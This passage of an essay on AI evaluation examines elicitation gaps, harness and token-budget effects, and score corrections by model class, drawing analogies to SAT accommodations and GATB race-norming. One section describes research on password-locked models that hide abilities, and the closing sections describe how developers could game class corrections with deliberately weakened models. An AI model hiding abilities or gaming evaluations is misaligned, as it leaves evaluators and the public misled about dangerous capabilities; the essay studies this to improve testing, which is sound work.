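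The DIF itself was partly reproducible. Between 31.5 and 38.5 percent of the questions in the top fifth for DIF in one group of owners were also in the top fifth for the other group, compared with 20 percent expected by chance. Zheng and Yang could not find what these questions had in common. They had two language models label 250 pairs of questions, each with one high-DIF question, for features such as spatial reasoning. No feature reliably distinguished the high-DIF questions from the others.

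Removing the high-DIF questions raised each family's average score on some benchmarks and lowered it on others. This is some evidence against the idea that faulty questions lower one family's scores on every benchmark, but it doesn't rule out a general handicap, because that would lower the family's ability estimate. The benchmarks also consist mostly of fixed questions with short answers, so the study provides little evidence about how token budgets or harnesses affect scores on long agentic tasks.

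In November 2026, Dhar and colleagues used about 100 small models to compare translations of the same test, rather than classes of models. Relative to English, 48.3 percent of the questions they tested in a school mathematics benchmark showed significant DIF, as did 31.8 percent in Global MMLU, a multilingual exam. Averaged over both benchmarks, the shift for these questions was equivalent to a change of about 38 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer. Swahili had the highest rate of DIF on Global MMLU, at 69 percent.

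Dhar and colleagues separated faulty translations from a language's overall difficulty by aligning the scales on the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages. This removes any effect that all the questions share, so a language that made every question equally harder would show no DIF. The overall effect would still appear in the average scores for each language, because the same models answered every version. An evaluator could use the same design for token budgets or harnesses by running the same models under two sets of conditions. The average change for each class would show whether one class gained more overall, and the DIF analysis would show which tasks changed most.

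## Correcting the test conditions and retesting

The most direct way to correct scores that are too low for a class of models is to improve the test and run it again. The evaluator raises the token budget, repairs the harness or fixes the grader, then reports the new scores without adjusting them, so every score still reflects what a model did. The danger is that an evaluator who expects a class's scores to rise can keep changing the test until they do.

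The evaluator also has to retest every model, not only the class that seems underrated. Suppose a new harness would raise one class's scores by 15 points and the other models' scores by 5. If only that class gets the new harness, its scores will be 5 points too high relative to the rest. A line with a slope of 0.8, fitted to the other models' old scores, will overpredict the class's performance by 4 points.

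### METR's procedure for repairing failures

In 2024 METR published guidelines for improving test conditions without simply fitting them to the test. The aim is to estimate what a model could do with a moderate amount of further elicitation. The evaluator works on a development set of practice tasks separate from the test and sorts the model's failures there into three kinds.

Spurious failures are unrelated to the model's underlying ability, and a little training, a harness change or a bug fix removes them on almost any kind of task. METR's examples include software that cuts off part of the instructions, a model that refuses on ethical grounds, and a model that submits its answer without checking it despite having plenty of tokens left. Real failures, such as misunderstanding a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. Trade-offs have an easy fix that might hurt performance elsewhere.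 For example, an agent may run out of tokens because it checks every step too carefully, but telling it to check less could cause mistakes on other tasks.

The evaluator first gives the model the best available harness and basic training in following instructions and using tools. The evaluator then finds the main causes of failure on the development set, addresses them and reruns the tasks. The evaluator repeats this cycle until no spurious failures remain and every major cause of failure has been addressed, or at least the top five if new ones keep appearing.

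The model attempts the test set only after that. The evaluator repairs spurious failures on the test set by rerunning the task, continuing from the point of failure or counting the run as a success, but still counts real failures as failures. The evaluator decides during development whether to repair trade-offs on the test set too or count any that remain as failures. An outside reviewer can read the transcripts to check that the evaluator followed these rules.

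A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests overfitting, meaning that the changes help with the development tasks but do little for others. METR recommends comparing the result with that of an agent less closely fitted to the development tasks. A low success rate on easy tasks suggests the elicitation is still poor.

Many of the harness problems described earlier would count as spurious, such as Kimi K3's tendency to leave out a required field when calling one editor. Token limits are harder to classify, and two reviewers could easily disagree about the same stopped run. METR treats a wrongly set limit as a bug and treats running out of tokens through too much caution as a trade-off. It counts a run as a real failure if the agent sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens its plans will use.

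Such disagreements can change a score considerably. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, and a reviewer mistakes 10 of its ordinary failures for spurious ones. Rerunning those 10 tasks raises the expected score from 50 to 55, and counting them as successes raises it to 60. A reviewer who looks harder for spurious failures in one class's transcripts could therefore seem to confirm the evaluator's suspicion that the test underpredicts that class, even if it doesn't. Hiding which model produced each transcript would reduce this risk, though reviewers may recognize a model by its style.

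METR's rules deliberately favor higher scores. If removing or redoing runs lowers the total score significantly, METR considers that evidence of gaming. It allows evaluators to alter a task that seems too easy only if there is a clear bug or if people also find the task easier than before. These rules make sense for a test of dangerous capabilities, where a developer may want a low score, but they could make predictions of ordinary performance too high.

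METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". When it published them, it had not run a full evaluation this way or tested whether the three kinds of failure behave as described.

### What METR and AISI have done since

METR's work in 2026 includes parts of this procedure, such as checking token budgets and repairing a faulty grader, but its estimates remain imprecise. METR (2026) estimated that Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at a 50 percent success rate was about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because models tend to do well or badly on the same tasks. Even so, a retest could add an hour to a model's estimate by chance.

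Under AISI's checklist for elicitation experiments, researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a pilot study, and guard against test answers leaking into development. They look for glaring failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, and try prompting techniques that might help. They also record what did not work, so that colleagues know how many attempts a success took. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as evolving norms.

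AISI also adapts elicitation to the attacker it has in mind. A criminal with little technical skill may only be able to write a clever prompt, while a well-funded group can pay for many agents working together.

### One standard condition or the best for each model

An evaluator can give every model the same harness, budget and answer format, or look for the conditions that suit each model best. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes either using one specified harness for all models or testing every model in several harnesses and reporting how much of the variation comes from the models, the harnesses and their combination. It cites a software benchmark on which six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a standard harness. Moving Claude Opus 4.5 alone to Claude Code raised its score from 45.9 to 55.4 percent.

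That comparison is between the spread among six models and a single harness change that happened to be large. The more systematic results from Yao and colleagues support the argument when models are closely matched. The average scores of their eight strongest models are within 5 points of each other, while changing the harness shifted each of those models' scores by 5 to 9.5 points. Across all ten models, though, average scores differ by up to 18 points between models and only 7 between harnesses.

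The right policy depends on how the score will be used. A standard condition is best for ranking models if it resembles the one the buyer will use. A buyer who plans to tune a harness for whichever model wins should compare the models after similar tuning. If the evaluator does not know who the buyers are, results from several harnesses are more useful than one ranking.

To check whether a model crosses a danger threshold, the evaluator needs to test it under the best conditions that the relevant attackers could find, even if a standard harness would make the comparison between models fairer.

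Forecasting requires test conditions that stay comparable over time, which is a reason to standardize them. But conditions that are too restrictive flatten the trend, as AISI's capped time horizons show. When evaluators have to loosen the conditions, they should run some older models under both the old and new ones. Otherwise, they cannot tell how much of a jump in results comes from the new models and how much from the new conditions.

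### Why the best score is too high

Choosing the best condition by looking at the test scores introduces a bias of its own. Suppose a model is equally good in five harnesses, and each score has an independent standard error of 4 points, about what a model with an even chance on each of 150 tasks would have. Some scores will be too high by luck and others too low, and the highest is probably one of the lucky ones. On average it will be

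4 × 1.16 = 4.7 points

too high, where 1.16 is the expected maximum of five draws from a standard normal distribution. The bias grows with the number of harnesses:

| Equally good harnesses tried | Average excess of the top score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 2.3 points |
| 5 | 4.7 points |
| 10 | 6.2 points |
| 20 | 7.5 points |

If an evaluator tries ten harnesses on new models and two on old ones, the new models gain a false advantage of almost 4 points. The bias is smaller when one harness really is better. If one of five harnesses is 10 points better than the rest, it will usually get the highest score, and that score will be less than half a point too high on average.

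The remedy is to choose the harness on one set of tasks and report the score on another. A harness that did well on the first set by luck then has no advantage on the second, provided the tasks are different enough. Yao and colleagues divided the tasks into five groups, keeping tasks with the same grading template in the same group to avoid overlap. They chose harnesses using four groups and measured the results on the fifth, then rotated the groups. They repeated the whole process 20 times.

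OpenCode had the highest average score of the seven harnesses. In the full results, giving each model its own top-scoring harness instead of OpenCode seems to add about 1.1 points to the average. But on tasks that weren't used to choose the harnesses, individually chosen harnesses did no better than a single shared one. The difference was between −0.14 and +0.14 points, depending on how the researchers defined a template.

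The apparent gain in the share of tasks completed in full shrank less, from about 3 percentage points to between 2.5 and 2.7 on separate tasks. Using a separate harness for each model therefore helped a little with finishing whole tasks. For average scores, it mattered more to avoid a shared harness in which one model's score collapses, as Qwen3.8-27B's did in Goose.

Redesigning a harness can raise scores much more than choosing among existing ones. *Self-Harness* (2026) tested three models on three benchmarks, using automatic edits to the harness based on failures in one set of tasks. The model, tools and budget stayed the same. Scores rose on both those tasks and a held-out set in all nine combinations, and GLM-5's score on AppWorld, a test of work across several apps, rose from 44.4 to 85.0 percent. But the method accepted edits only if they did not lower the score on either set, so the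 held-out tasks also influenced which edits were kept. A third, untouched set would give a less biased estimate of the gains.

### Extra time for students with disabilities

Educational testers have long changed test conditions for one group. A student with dyslexia may understand a passage but read it too slowly to finish the test. Testing programs therefore offer accommodations, and extra time is among the most common. Testers have often justified accommodations by the interaction hypothesis, under which an accommodation should raise the scores of students who need it and leave other students' scores unchanged.

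Testing the hypothesis requires a two-by-two experiment in which students with and without disabilities take the test under standard and changed conditions. An evaluator could test two classes of models the same way. If a larger token budget raises the new class's scores by 15 points and the old class's by 4, the smaller budget lowered the new class's scores by 11 points more than the old class's. Neither class should start near the maximum score, because a class that scores 95 out of 100 cannot gain 15 points.

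The evidence from students only partly supports the hypothesis. *The Effects of Test Accommodation on Test Performance*, by Sireci, Li and Scarpati, reviewed 38 empirical studies, including some on students still learning English. Extra time fairly consistently helped students with disabilities more than others, but the others often gained too. In a meta-analysis it cites, extra time raised scores by 0.37 standard deviations for students with disabilities and 0.30 for the rest. The National Research Council's *Keeping Score for All* (2004) quotes the review's conclusion that the hypothesis, as usually stated, is "on shaky ground". A later research summary, *Accommodations Toolkit*, lists four more studies in which extra time had no differential effect.

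Sireci and colleagues also report how SAT scores changed when students took the test a second time, and how much students without disabilities would gain from 50 percent more time:

| Students and conditions | Verbal | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Learning disability, standard time then extra time | +44.6 | +38.1 |
| Learning disability, extra time then standard time | −8.6 | −6.1 |
| No disability, standard time twice | +12.9 | +11.8 |
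| No disability, estimated effect of extra time | about +10 | about +20 |

Students usually improve by about 12 points on a second attempt, so the effect of extra time is smaller than the first row suggests. After subtracting that improvement, extra time raised the scores of students with learning disabilities by roughly 21 to 32 points in the verbal section and 18 to 26 in mathematics. The verbal gain is clearly larger than the 10 points other students would get from extra time, but the mathematics gain is about the same as theirs. These comparisons are rough because the students were not randomly assigned to conditions, and some may have asked for extra time because their first score was unusually low.

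The strict hypothesis matters for students because testers give extra time to only some of them. If everyone would benefit from it, the students who don't get it can reasonably complain. An AI evaluator can avoid the problem by giving every model the larger budget.

### Whether scores with extra time predict too much

Giving a group more time can also raise its scores so much that they overpredict later performance. Braun, Kaplan and Ragosta (1986), in *The Predictive Validity of the Scholastic Aptitude Test for Disabled Students*, studied almost 1,000 students who had taken the SAT with extra time and more than 650 disabled students who had taken it under standard conditions. Scores with extra time tended strongly to overpredict first-year college grades, most of all for students with learning disabilities, except among students with impaired hearing.

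Adding high-school grades made the average prediction good, but only because errors canceled out. The equation overpredicted the strongest third of students and underpredicted the weakest third.

*Predictive Validity of SAT I Reasoning Test for Test-Takers with Learning Disabilities* (Laitusis, Mandinach and Camara, 2002) examined a later version of the test. Sireci and colleagues report its finding that scores earned with extra time overpredicted the grades of men with learning disabilities by 0.21 standard deviations and those of women by only 0.02. Adding high-school grades to the equation eliminated the error for men but made the prediction for women too low.

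The SAT ordinarily underpredicts women's grades, so an error near zero for women with learning disabilities suggests that they earned lower grades than other women with the same scores. It ordinarily overpredicts men's grades, so extra time probably does not account for the whole 0.21 error for men with learning disabilities.

*Performance and Persistence* (Ragosta, Braun and Kaplan, 1991), a follow-up study, casts further doubt on extra time as the cause. It used students' overall college averages instead of their first-year grades. The SAT slightly overpredicted these averages for students with learning disabilities, whether or not they had taken it with extra time. Extra time cannot explain the overprediction for students who took the standard version, so something else must explain at least part of the error.

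The students may have done worse in college than their SAT scores implied because they didn't have extra time in their college exams. Gregg, Mather and colleagues (2002), in *The Flagging Test Scores of Individuals with Disabilities*, point out that nobody knew whether they had it. They argued that a proper study would compare students who had extra time both on the SAT and in college. The four authors formed the majority of a six-member expert panel set up after a lawsuit over extended-time scores, and one of them, Sireci, also co-wrote the review of accommodations.

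The same mismatch could arise with AI models, though this is an inference. If a retest allows far more tokens than customers do, and the extra tokens help one class more than another, the retest will overpredict that class's performance for those customers instead of underpredicting it. The retest should use the token budget that customers allow, unless its purpose is to find the model's maximum performance.

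Lindstrom (2006), in *The Role of Extended Time on the SAT® Reasoning Test*, found no real evidence that scores meant something different with extra time. But a test can measure the same thing under both conditions and still predict outcomes differently, so an evaluator who changes the conditions still has to check the new scores against deployment outcomes.

### Models with deliberately hidden abilities

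A retest can also leave a score too low. When a model still fails after better prompting, the evaluator cannot usually tell whether it lacks the ability or needs a different technique. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) avoids this problem by training models to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. The researchers know the ability is there, so they can see which techniques recover it.

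The researchers hid the ability using either ordinary password-locking or a new method, based on a technique called circuit-breaking, that made it harder to recover. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability in both kinds of model, but steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it runs, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the models trained with the new method. Combining techniques seemed to help, and the researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever possible.

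The study shows that if better prompts do not improve a model's score, that is only weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. It does not show how large ordinary elicitation gaps are, because deliberately hidden abilities may be easier or harder to recover than those that a poor harness happens to suppress. METR suggests testing a whole evaluation procedure in a related way, by running it on a password-locked model and seeing whether the procedure recovers the full score.

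Anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, but outside evaluators may only be able to prompt a closed model. If they use the strongest technique available for each model, this difference in access could make them underestimate closed models more than open ones. This is an inference, but it gives evaluators a reason to ask developers for fine-tuning access when the result will be used to judge whether a model crosses a danger threshold.

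### What a report should disclose

The College Board used to flag SAT scores from extended-time tests for colleges. Gregg and colleagues recommended ending this practice, partly because the flag revealed that a student had a disability. Education Next's *Disabling the SAT* reports that the College Board did so in 2002 to avoid further litigation. The Los Angeles Times' *Extra Time Given for SAT Testing Will No Longer Be Noted* reports that some educators worried students without disabilities would now seek extra time. AI models have no comparable claim to privacy, and developers have a similar incentive to choose favorable conditions, so evaluators should flag scores from tests whose conditions were changed.

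Published research often omits basic test conditions. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, programming and other applied fields. Among those whose full text they could analyze, only 18.4 percent gave the date of the test. Of 524 papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2 percent made clear whether it was on. Yet an estimated 52.5 percent of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested.

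The audit also found that the typical paper tested a model behind the best one available at the time. The median gap was 10.45 points on Epoch AI's capability index, more than the 7.9-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But most papers gave no test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated it. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Researchers who state their test dates may also be more careful in other ways, so the true gap for the other papers is uncertain.

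A language model extracted most of this information, and the search missed an estimated 40 percent of relevant papers in the two subject areas the researchers checked. They did not rerun any tests, so they cannot say how many conclusions would change under better conditions. The rate of disclosure is the more useful result, because a reader who doesn't know whether reasoning was on cannot judge whether a low score reflects the model or the setting.

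Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for authors. It includes the exact model version, test date, reasoning mode, tools and harness, prompting strategy and sampling settings (which control how random the model's answers are). A report should also give the token, turn and time limits and the share of each model class's runs that hit them, so that readers can look for underprediction.

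After a retest, the report should also state how many harnesses and prompts the evaluator tried for each class, which tasks it used to choose among them, and whether those tasks also produced the reported score. It should show each class's scores before and after repairs, along with the number of failures that reviewers judged spurious. METR also asks evaluators to describe why the model fell short in every imperfect test run, and to declare that they know of no easy way to improve its performance dramatically. Ideally, a second team then tests that declaration by trying to beat the score.

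## Adjusting scores by class

An evaluator cannot always retest models, because a developer may have withdrawn an older one or the budget may cover long runs of only a few. The evaluator can then keep the test unchanged and adjust how scores are converted into predictions. To estimate the gap that needs correcting, the evaluator needs deployment outcomes for at least some models in every class.

### Constants, separate equations and missing variables

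The simplest correction adds a constant to one class's scores. In the earlier two-class example, class B's line ran 12 points above class A's, and both had a slope of 0.8. Adding 12 / 0.8 = 15 points to every class B score puts both classes on class A's line.

Adding a constant to every score in a class works badly when the amount of underprediction changes with the score. Suppose a test takes a fifth off every score in one class. A model that should score 25 gets 20, and one that should score 100 gets 80, so they need corrections of 5 and 20 points. A constant of 12.5 would give the weak model too much and the strong one too little. *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, a course outline, describes a similar problem with bonus points on hiring tests. If the lower-scoring group's scores are also less spread out, few of its members will reach a high cut-off even with the bonus.

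Fitting a separate equation to each class allows the slopes to differ, but the estimates are less precise. In a class of eight models, the line is fitted to only eight points, so one or two odd results can tilt it.

Both corrections adjust for the underprediction without removing its cause. They would look the same whether class B does better than its scores suggest because of a token cap, an awkward harness or easier customers. In the study of the ACT, Sawyer likewise notes that a constant for a group of students stands in for many characteristics that test scores and school grades don't measure. An evaluator who later raises the token cap but keeps the constant will correct for the cap twice.

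Adding the missing variable to a shared equation can get closer to the cause. Suppose the cap stopped 10 percent of class A's runs on average and 40 percent of class B's. Suppose also that, among models with equal scores, each extra percentage point of stopped runs goes with 0.4 points of extra performance in deployment. That explains the whole gap, since 0.4 × 30 = 12, and one equation serves every model:

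Y = 6 + 0.8X + 0.4C

where C is the percentage of the model's runs that the cap stopped. A class B model with only 10 percent of its runs stopped now gets no special treatment, whereas a class constant would have raised its prediction by 12 points. A class A model with 40 percent stopped gets the help it needs.

This works only if C varies within the classes. If the cap stopped exactly 10 percent of runs for every class A model and 40 percent for every class B model, C would give the same information as the class label, and the equation would fit equally well if the real cause were some other difference between the classes. Even the right equation only estimates how much the stopped runs would have added to the score, but a retest would show which of them succeed.

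Sawyer also mentions that an institution with several predictors can drop the ones that work most differently across groups, if the rest predict almost as well. Gamache and Novick were studying this option in 1985, when nobody knew how often colleges could use it without losing accuracy. An AI evaluator could likewise drop a benchmark whose answer format one class of models handles badly.

### How much of an estimated gap to correct

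Suppose a regression estimates that a class of models does 6 points better in deployment than other models with the same test scores, with a standard error of 4 points. The evaluator could raise the predictions for that class by the full 6 points, or leave them unchanged because the gap is not statistically significant. Partial pooling raises them by an amount in between, which depends on how large such gaps usually are.

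Suppose the true gaps between classes average zero and have a standard deviation of 3 points. Large gaps are then rare, and an estimate of 6 is probably a smaller gap plus some luck. The best estimate is

d × τ² / (τ² + s²) = 6 × 9 / (9 + 16) ≈ 2.2

where d is the observed gap, s is its standard error and τ is the standard deviation of the true gaps. The evaluator should raise the class's predictions by about 2.2 points. If the standard error were 1 instead of 4, the same formula would keep 5.4 of the 6 points.

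Over many classes like this one, ignoring the gaps would leave a typical error of 3 points. Correcting each gap in full would raise that to 4 points, because the error in estimating a gap is typically larger than the gap itself. Partial pooling would reduce it to 2.4 points.

When the true gaps do not average zero, the formula pulls each estimate toward their average instead. The method's weak point is τ, which the evaluator has to estimate from other classes. Raising τ from 3 to 6 would almost double the correction, to 4.2 points, and an evaluator with noisy gaps from five classes could not reliably tell those two values apart. Partial pooling is also just a more cautious form of relabeling, since it does not explain why the class does better.

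### Whether a correction holds at another college

Researchers who study college admissions have enough data to estimate τ well. The 2016 study by Aguinis and colleagues covered 257,336 women and 220,433 men in 339 samples, each made up of one year's entrants at one college. On average, women earned grades 0.154 points higher than men with the same test scores. This advantage was statistically significant in 80.8 percent of the samples, and the estimated standard deviation of the true advantage across samples was 0.052.

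If the true gaps follow a bell curve, about 95 percent of them lie between 0.05 and 0.26 points, and the gap would almost never reverse for a student with average scores. But a correction based on the overall average would be three times too large at the low end of that range and only about 60 percent of what is needed at the high end. For Hispanic and white students, the average gap was smaller (0.104 points, in white students' favor) and varied more (0.074), so under the same assumption it would reverse in about 8 percent of samples.

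A college could use the gap among its own students instead of the average, but that gap is often misleading. Aguinis and colleagues found that sample size and other technical differences between samples explained about 81 percent of the variance in the observed gap between women and men. If a college finds a gap of 0.30 points with a standard error of 0.08, partial pooling would pull the estimate toward the average of 0.154, giving about 0.20.

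For an AI evaluator, the equivalent of another college is another company or another kind of work. No one has published a comparable estimate of τ for classes of models. An evaluator who applies one company's correction to another therefore has to guess how much to shrink it.

### Whether a correction holds in a later year

Sawyer tested corrections over time by fitting equations to one freshman class at each college and using them to predict the grades of another class two to four years later. One equation was the same for all students, one added a constant for a group, and the third kind was fitted separately to each group. All of them used four ACT scores and four high-school grades. In the table, the error is the predicted grade minus the earned grade at the median college, so a negative number is an underprediction. The last two columns give the share of colleges at which each correction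 made the predictions more accurate overall.

| Group | Error, common equation | Error, with constant | Constant helped | Separate equations helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | −0.05 | 0.00 | 54% | 39% |
| Men | +0.05 | −0.01 | 57% | 30% |
| Black and Mexican American students | +0.09 | +0.01 | 45% | 28% |
| Students aged 20 or older | −0.20 | −0.05 | 69% | 47% |

The constant removed most of the error for every group at the median college, but it often increased the error at individual colleges. For women, the largest overprediction at any college rose from 0.55 to 0.66 grade points. For Black and Mexican American students, the constant made predictions less accurate at more than half of the colleges, even though their grades had originally been overpredicted more than men's had.

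The constant worked best for older students, whose gap was by far the largest. Separate equations did worse than the constant for every group, probably because the samples were too small to fit them well. Sawyer required only 25 students from each group, and each separate equation had eight slopes to estimate.

Changes in grading explain many of the failures. The correction for women was typically about 0.05 points, but the change in women's average grades between the two classes had a standard deviation of 0.18 points across colleges. Where grades had fallen, the common equation's predictions were already too high, and raising them for women increased the error. The gaps between groups still tended to persist from one class to the next.

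The possible gain in accuracy was also small. At the median college, the common equation's systematic error made up about 2 percent of the mean squared error for women and 6 percent for older students. The rest came from differences between individual students that no group correction can account for. An AI evaluator should therefore expect a class correction to improve the average prediction for a class much more than the prediction for any one model.

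### Predicting new models from old ones

Sawyer's colleges went on giving the same test to similar students, whereas classes of AI models last only months. The six models that McFadyen and colleagues ran on their main benchmarks, three generations from each of two developers, all came out within ten months. By the time an evaluator has collected enough deployment outcomes for one generation, many customers will have moved on to the next. If newer models can make use of larger token budgets, a correction for the old generation will also tend to be too small for the new one, though this is an inference.

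The closest evidence for AI comes from *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026). They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which covered 23 percent of the possible scores, and built a method to predict the rest. For each of 27 models released up to GPT-5.1, they predicted the model's other scores using only a few of its own scores and data from earlier models. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five, and 2.57 with ten.

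Part of that improvement is automatic because the researchers counted each known score as a prediction with no error. If ten of a model's 25 public scores are known, 40 percent of its errors are zero by definition. The 9.20 figure is therefore the fairest guide to how well older models predict a new one, and it is large compared with the gaps between leading models.

Data on older models also quickly become less useful. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted scores for the newest third of their models, using three known scores from each. Predictions based on the middle third were better than those based on the oldest third. They conclude that a small evaluation of the new model helps more than additional data on older models.

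Their method predicts benchmark scores, not deployment outcomes, and their error figures don't show whether predictions for any class were too high or too low. The practical lesson probably still applies. An evaluator can start with the correction estimated for the previous generation, shrink it, and update it once the new model has completed even a few dozen real jobs.

### Within-group norming in American job offices

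The best-known American attempt to adjust scores by group involved the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), which state job offices gave to people looking for work. The adjustment had nothing to do with correcting underprediction. According to *Civil Rights* (1991), a hostile article in *Reason* magazine, the US Employment Service, a branch of the Department of Labor, introduced a new way of converting the scores in 1981. The Service called it within-group scoring, and it later became widely known as race-norming.

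A National Research Council committee reviewed the system in 1989. *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, a chapter of its report, explains how the conversion worked. An office turned an applicant's results into scores for five families of jobs, then converted each score to a percentile among Black workers, Hispanic workers or everyone else, depending on the applicant's group. In one job family, a Black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with 327 both received a 70. The office referred people to employers in order of these percentiles, and employers saw the percentiles but not the applicants' groups.

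If scores are equally spread out in each group, this amounts to adding the whole difference between the groups' averages to every score in the lower-scoring group. It makes the average scores equal whether or not the groups do equally well at work.

The committee found that a common regression line was somewhat more likely to overpredict than underpredict Black workers' job performance. A correction for differential prediction would therefore have lowered their scores slightly, if it changed them at all. Richard Seymour of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law argued that the tests underpredicted Black workers' performance, but the committee called this claim erroneous.

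Its own argument was about the weakness of the test. Scores correlated with supervisors' ratings at only about 0.3, so many people with low scores would have done the job well, and more of those people were Black or Hispanic. The committee illustrated this with 136 carpenters, using arbitrary cut-offs for passing the test and for good work:

| | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
|---|---|---|
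| Good workers who failed the test | 11 of 71 (15%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Poor workers among those who passed | 9 of 69 (13%) | 5 of 13 (38%) |

The test would have screened out good Black carpenters more than three times as often as good white ones. But Black carpenters who passed were also more likely to do poor work, so the test overpredicted their performance. Any weak test has the same effect on any group with lower average scores. The committee thought it unfair for these mistakes to fall mainly on people already burdened by discrimination, though it accepted that statistics alone could not settle the question.

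The committee also considered an adjustment tied directly to the weakness of the test, which adds

(1 − r²) × m

to each minority score. Here m is the difference between the groups' averages and r is the correlation between scores and performance. With r = 0.3, the formula adds 91 percent of the difference, almost the same as within-group scoring. With r = 0.9 it would add 19 percent, and with a perfect test nothing. A correction for underprediction follows a different logic, since the error it corrects can be zero even for a very weak test.

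The committee judged the loss in performance to be modest. Under its simpler assumptions, ranking by raw score would refer about 4 percent of minority applicants and 20 percent of majority applicants. Within-group scoring would raise the minority share to 20 percent and lower the correlation between scores and performance from 0.22 to 0.20. If the test overpredicted minority performance, the correlation would fall more, from 0.23 to 0.18. The committee recommended keeping score adjustments.

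### Objections and the 1991 ban

One objection was that the scores misled people. Reason describes an applicant named Holman, who took the test in Virginia in December 1989. A handout told applicants that a score of 50 meant they had done better than 49 percent of people nationwide, but the percentile compared them with their own group. The National Academies committee, which supported the adjustments, also called this practice deceptive. It wanted employers and applicants to see the within-group percentile, labeled with the group, next to an estimate of the person's chance of being an above-average worker.

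The Departments of Labor and Justice reached opposite conclusions about whether the adjustments were legal and fair, according to the National Academies' *Issues in Equity and Law*. William Bradford Reynolds, who had led the Justice Department's civil rights division, considered the adjustments intentional racial discrimination. Some white applicants lost referrals to people with lower raw scores and somewhat lower predicted performance.

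The conversion tables were weak too. The National Academies' *Central Recommendations* describes the samples behind them as "idiosyncratic convenience samples", with particularly poor data on Native Americans. The Employment Service had also calculated the differences between groups by pooling all the jobs in a family, which confuses differences between groups with differences between jobs. *Central Recommendations* gives an example in which the pooled difference was 7 points, but the difference between groups within the same job was 6.

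Congress ended the practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, with almost no opposition from either party. Section 106 forbids adjusting the scores of employment tests, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The ban applies even to adjustments that would make scores more accurate, so if a hiring test underpredicted women's performance, an employer still could not add points to their scores.

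The remaining option was to improve the tests. The 1989 committee had already asked the Employment Service to make the GATB less dependent on speed, because nobody could expect to finish it and early evidence suggested that the time pressure might affect racial groups differently. After the ban, the National Academies' *Developing New Norms* urged the Department of Labor to look for selection methods that predicted performance better and excluded fewer minority applicants.

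### Which objections apply to models

The objection to adjusting scores by group, that each applicant deserves to be treated as an individual, does not apply to models. Neither does the argument for within-group norming, because no one needs old and new models to be chosen at equal rates. Converting scores to percentiles within each generation would also hide the progress that buyers and governments want to see.

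The complaint that adjusted scores are misleading applies fully here. A buyer who sees a coding score of 70 will assume that the model solved 70 percent of the tasks. If it solved 62 percent and the evaluator added 8 points for its class, the report should give both numbers, name the class and explain how the evaluator estimated the 8 points. Leaving the score alone and adjusting only the prediction is clearer still, because readers already understand that a prediction is an estimate. The committee proposed something similar for military veterans, whom federal law favors in job referrals. Their scores would get a bonus of an eighth to a quarter of a standard deviation, the referral slip would disclose the bonus, and employers would also see an unadjusted estimate of performance.

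Poor reference samples are a bigger problem for models than they were for the GATB. The Employment Service had data from hundreds of studies of workers, but an AI evaluator may have ten models in a class, all released before the one whose performance the evaluator wants to predict. The committee's warning about pooling different jobs also applies, so the evaluator should estimate the gap within each kind of work.

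Adjusting one developer's predictions upward by 8 points can also make a competitor lose a contract. Companies can at least argue about the method before they submit a model, which job applicants could not do.

### Who decides what counts as a class

The GATB committee worried that some applicants might claim minority status at the job office to get the higher percentile and then not mention it at work. If a class of models received a score bonus, developers would have far more ways to exploit it, because they control what their models are called and how those models behave. No one yet gives models such a bonus, so the examples that follow are inferences.

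Suppose an evaluator adds 8 points to the predictions for reasoning models. A developer could gain those points by giving an ordinary model a brief reasoning mode that doesn't improve its performance. A developer whose models form their own class could create a correction deliberately. It could submit several minor models with settings that lower their test scores, wait for them to do well with customers, and then submit its flagship with proper settings. The evaluator would then add points to the flagship's prediction even though its test score had not been lowered.

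A developer benefits from a low estimate in tests for dangerous capabilities, so it has an incentive to argue that its new model belongs to a new class with no record of underprediction.

A model can belong to several classes at once, for example by being new, open-weight and built for reasoning. If most new models are also reasoning models, separate regressions might estimate a 6-point gap for each class when both are measuring the same gap. Adding the two corrections would then raise the prediction for a new reasoning model by 12 points instead of 6.

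Developer may not be a good way to divide models into classes. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed all other models from the same developer, their predictions did not become clearly worse, though one of their two error measures came close to their strict significance threshold. Removing models with very similar score patterns did make the predictions worse. However, they cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI that found a general capability factor and a further pattern specific to the developer.

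The evaluator, not the developer, should assign models to classes, using a rule that is published before developers submit their models and based on something the evaluator can measure. Estimating each developer's correction only from other developers' models would remove the reward for submitting deliberately weakened models, but this is impossible when a class contains only one developer's models. Each correction should expire on a set date unless new outcomes support it.

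Developers can also exploit measured variables. In the equation that includes stopped runs, each extra percentage point of stopped runs raises the prediction by 0.4 points. If the cap stops a run that would have succeeded, the lower score reduces the prediction by more than the correction raises it. But a developer could train its model to keep working on hopeless tasks until the tokens run out, which would raise the prediction without lowering the score. To catch this, the evaluator can continue a random sample of the stopped runs with a larger budget. If almost none of them succeed, the model should not get the correction.

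## Setting thresholds when scores may be too low

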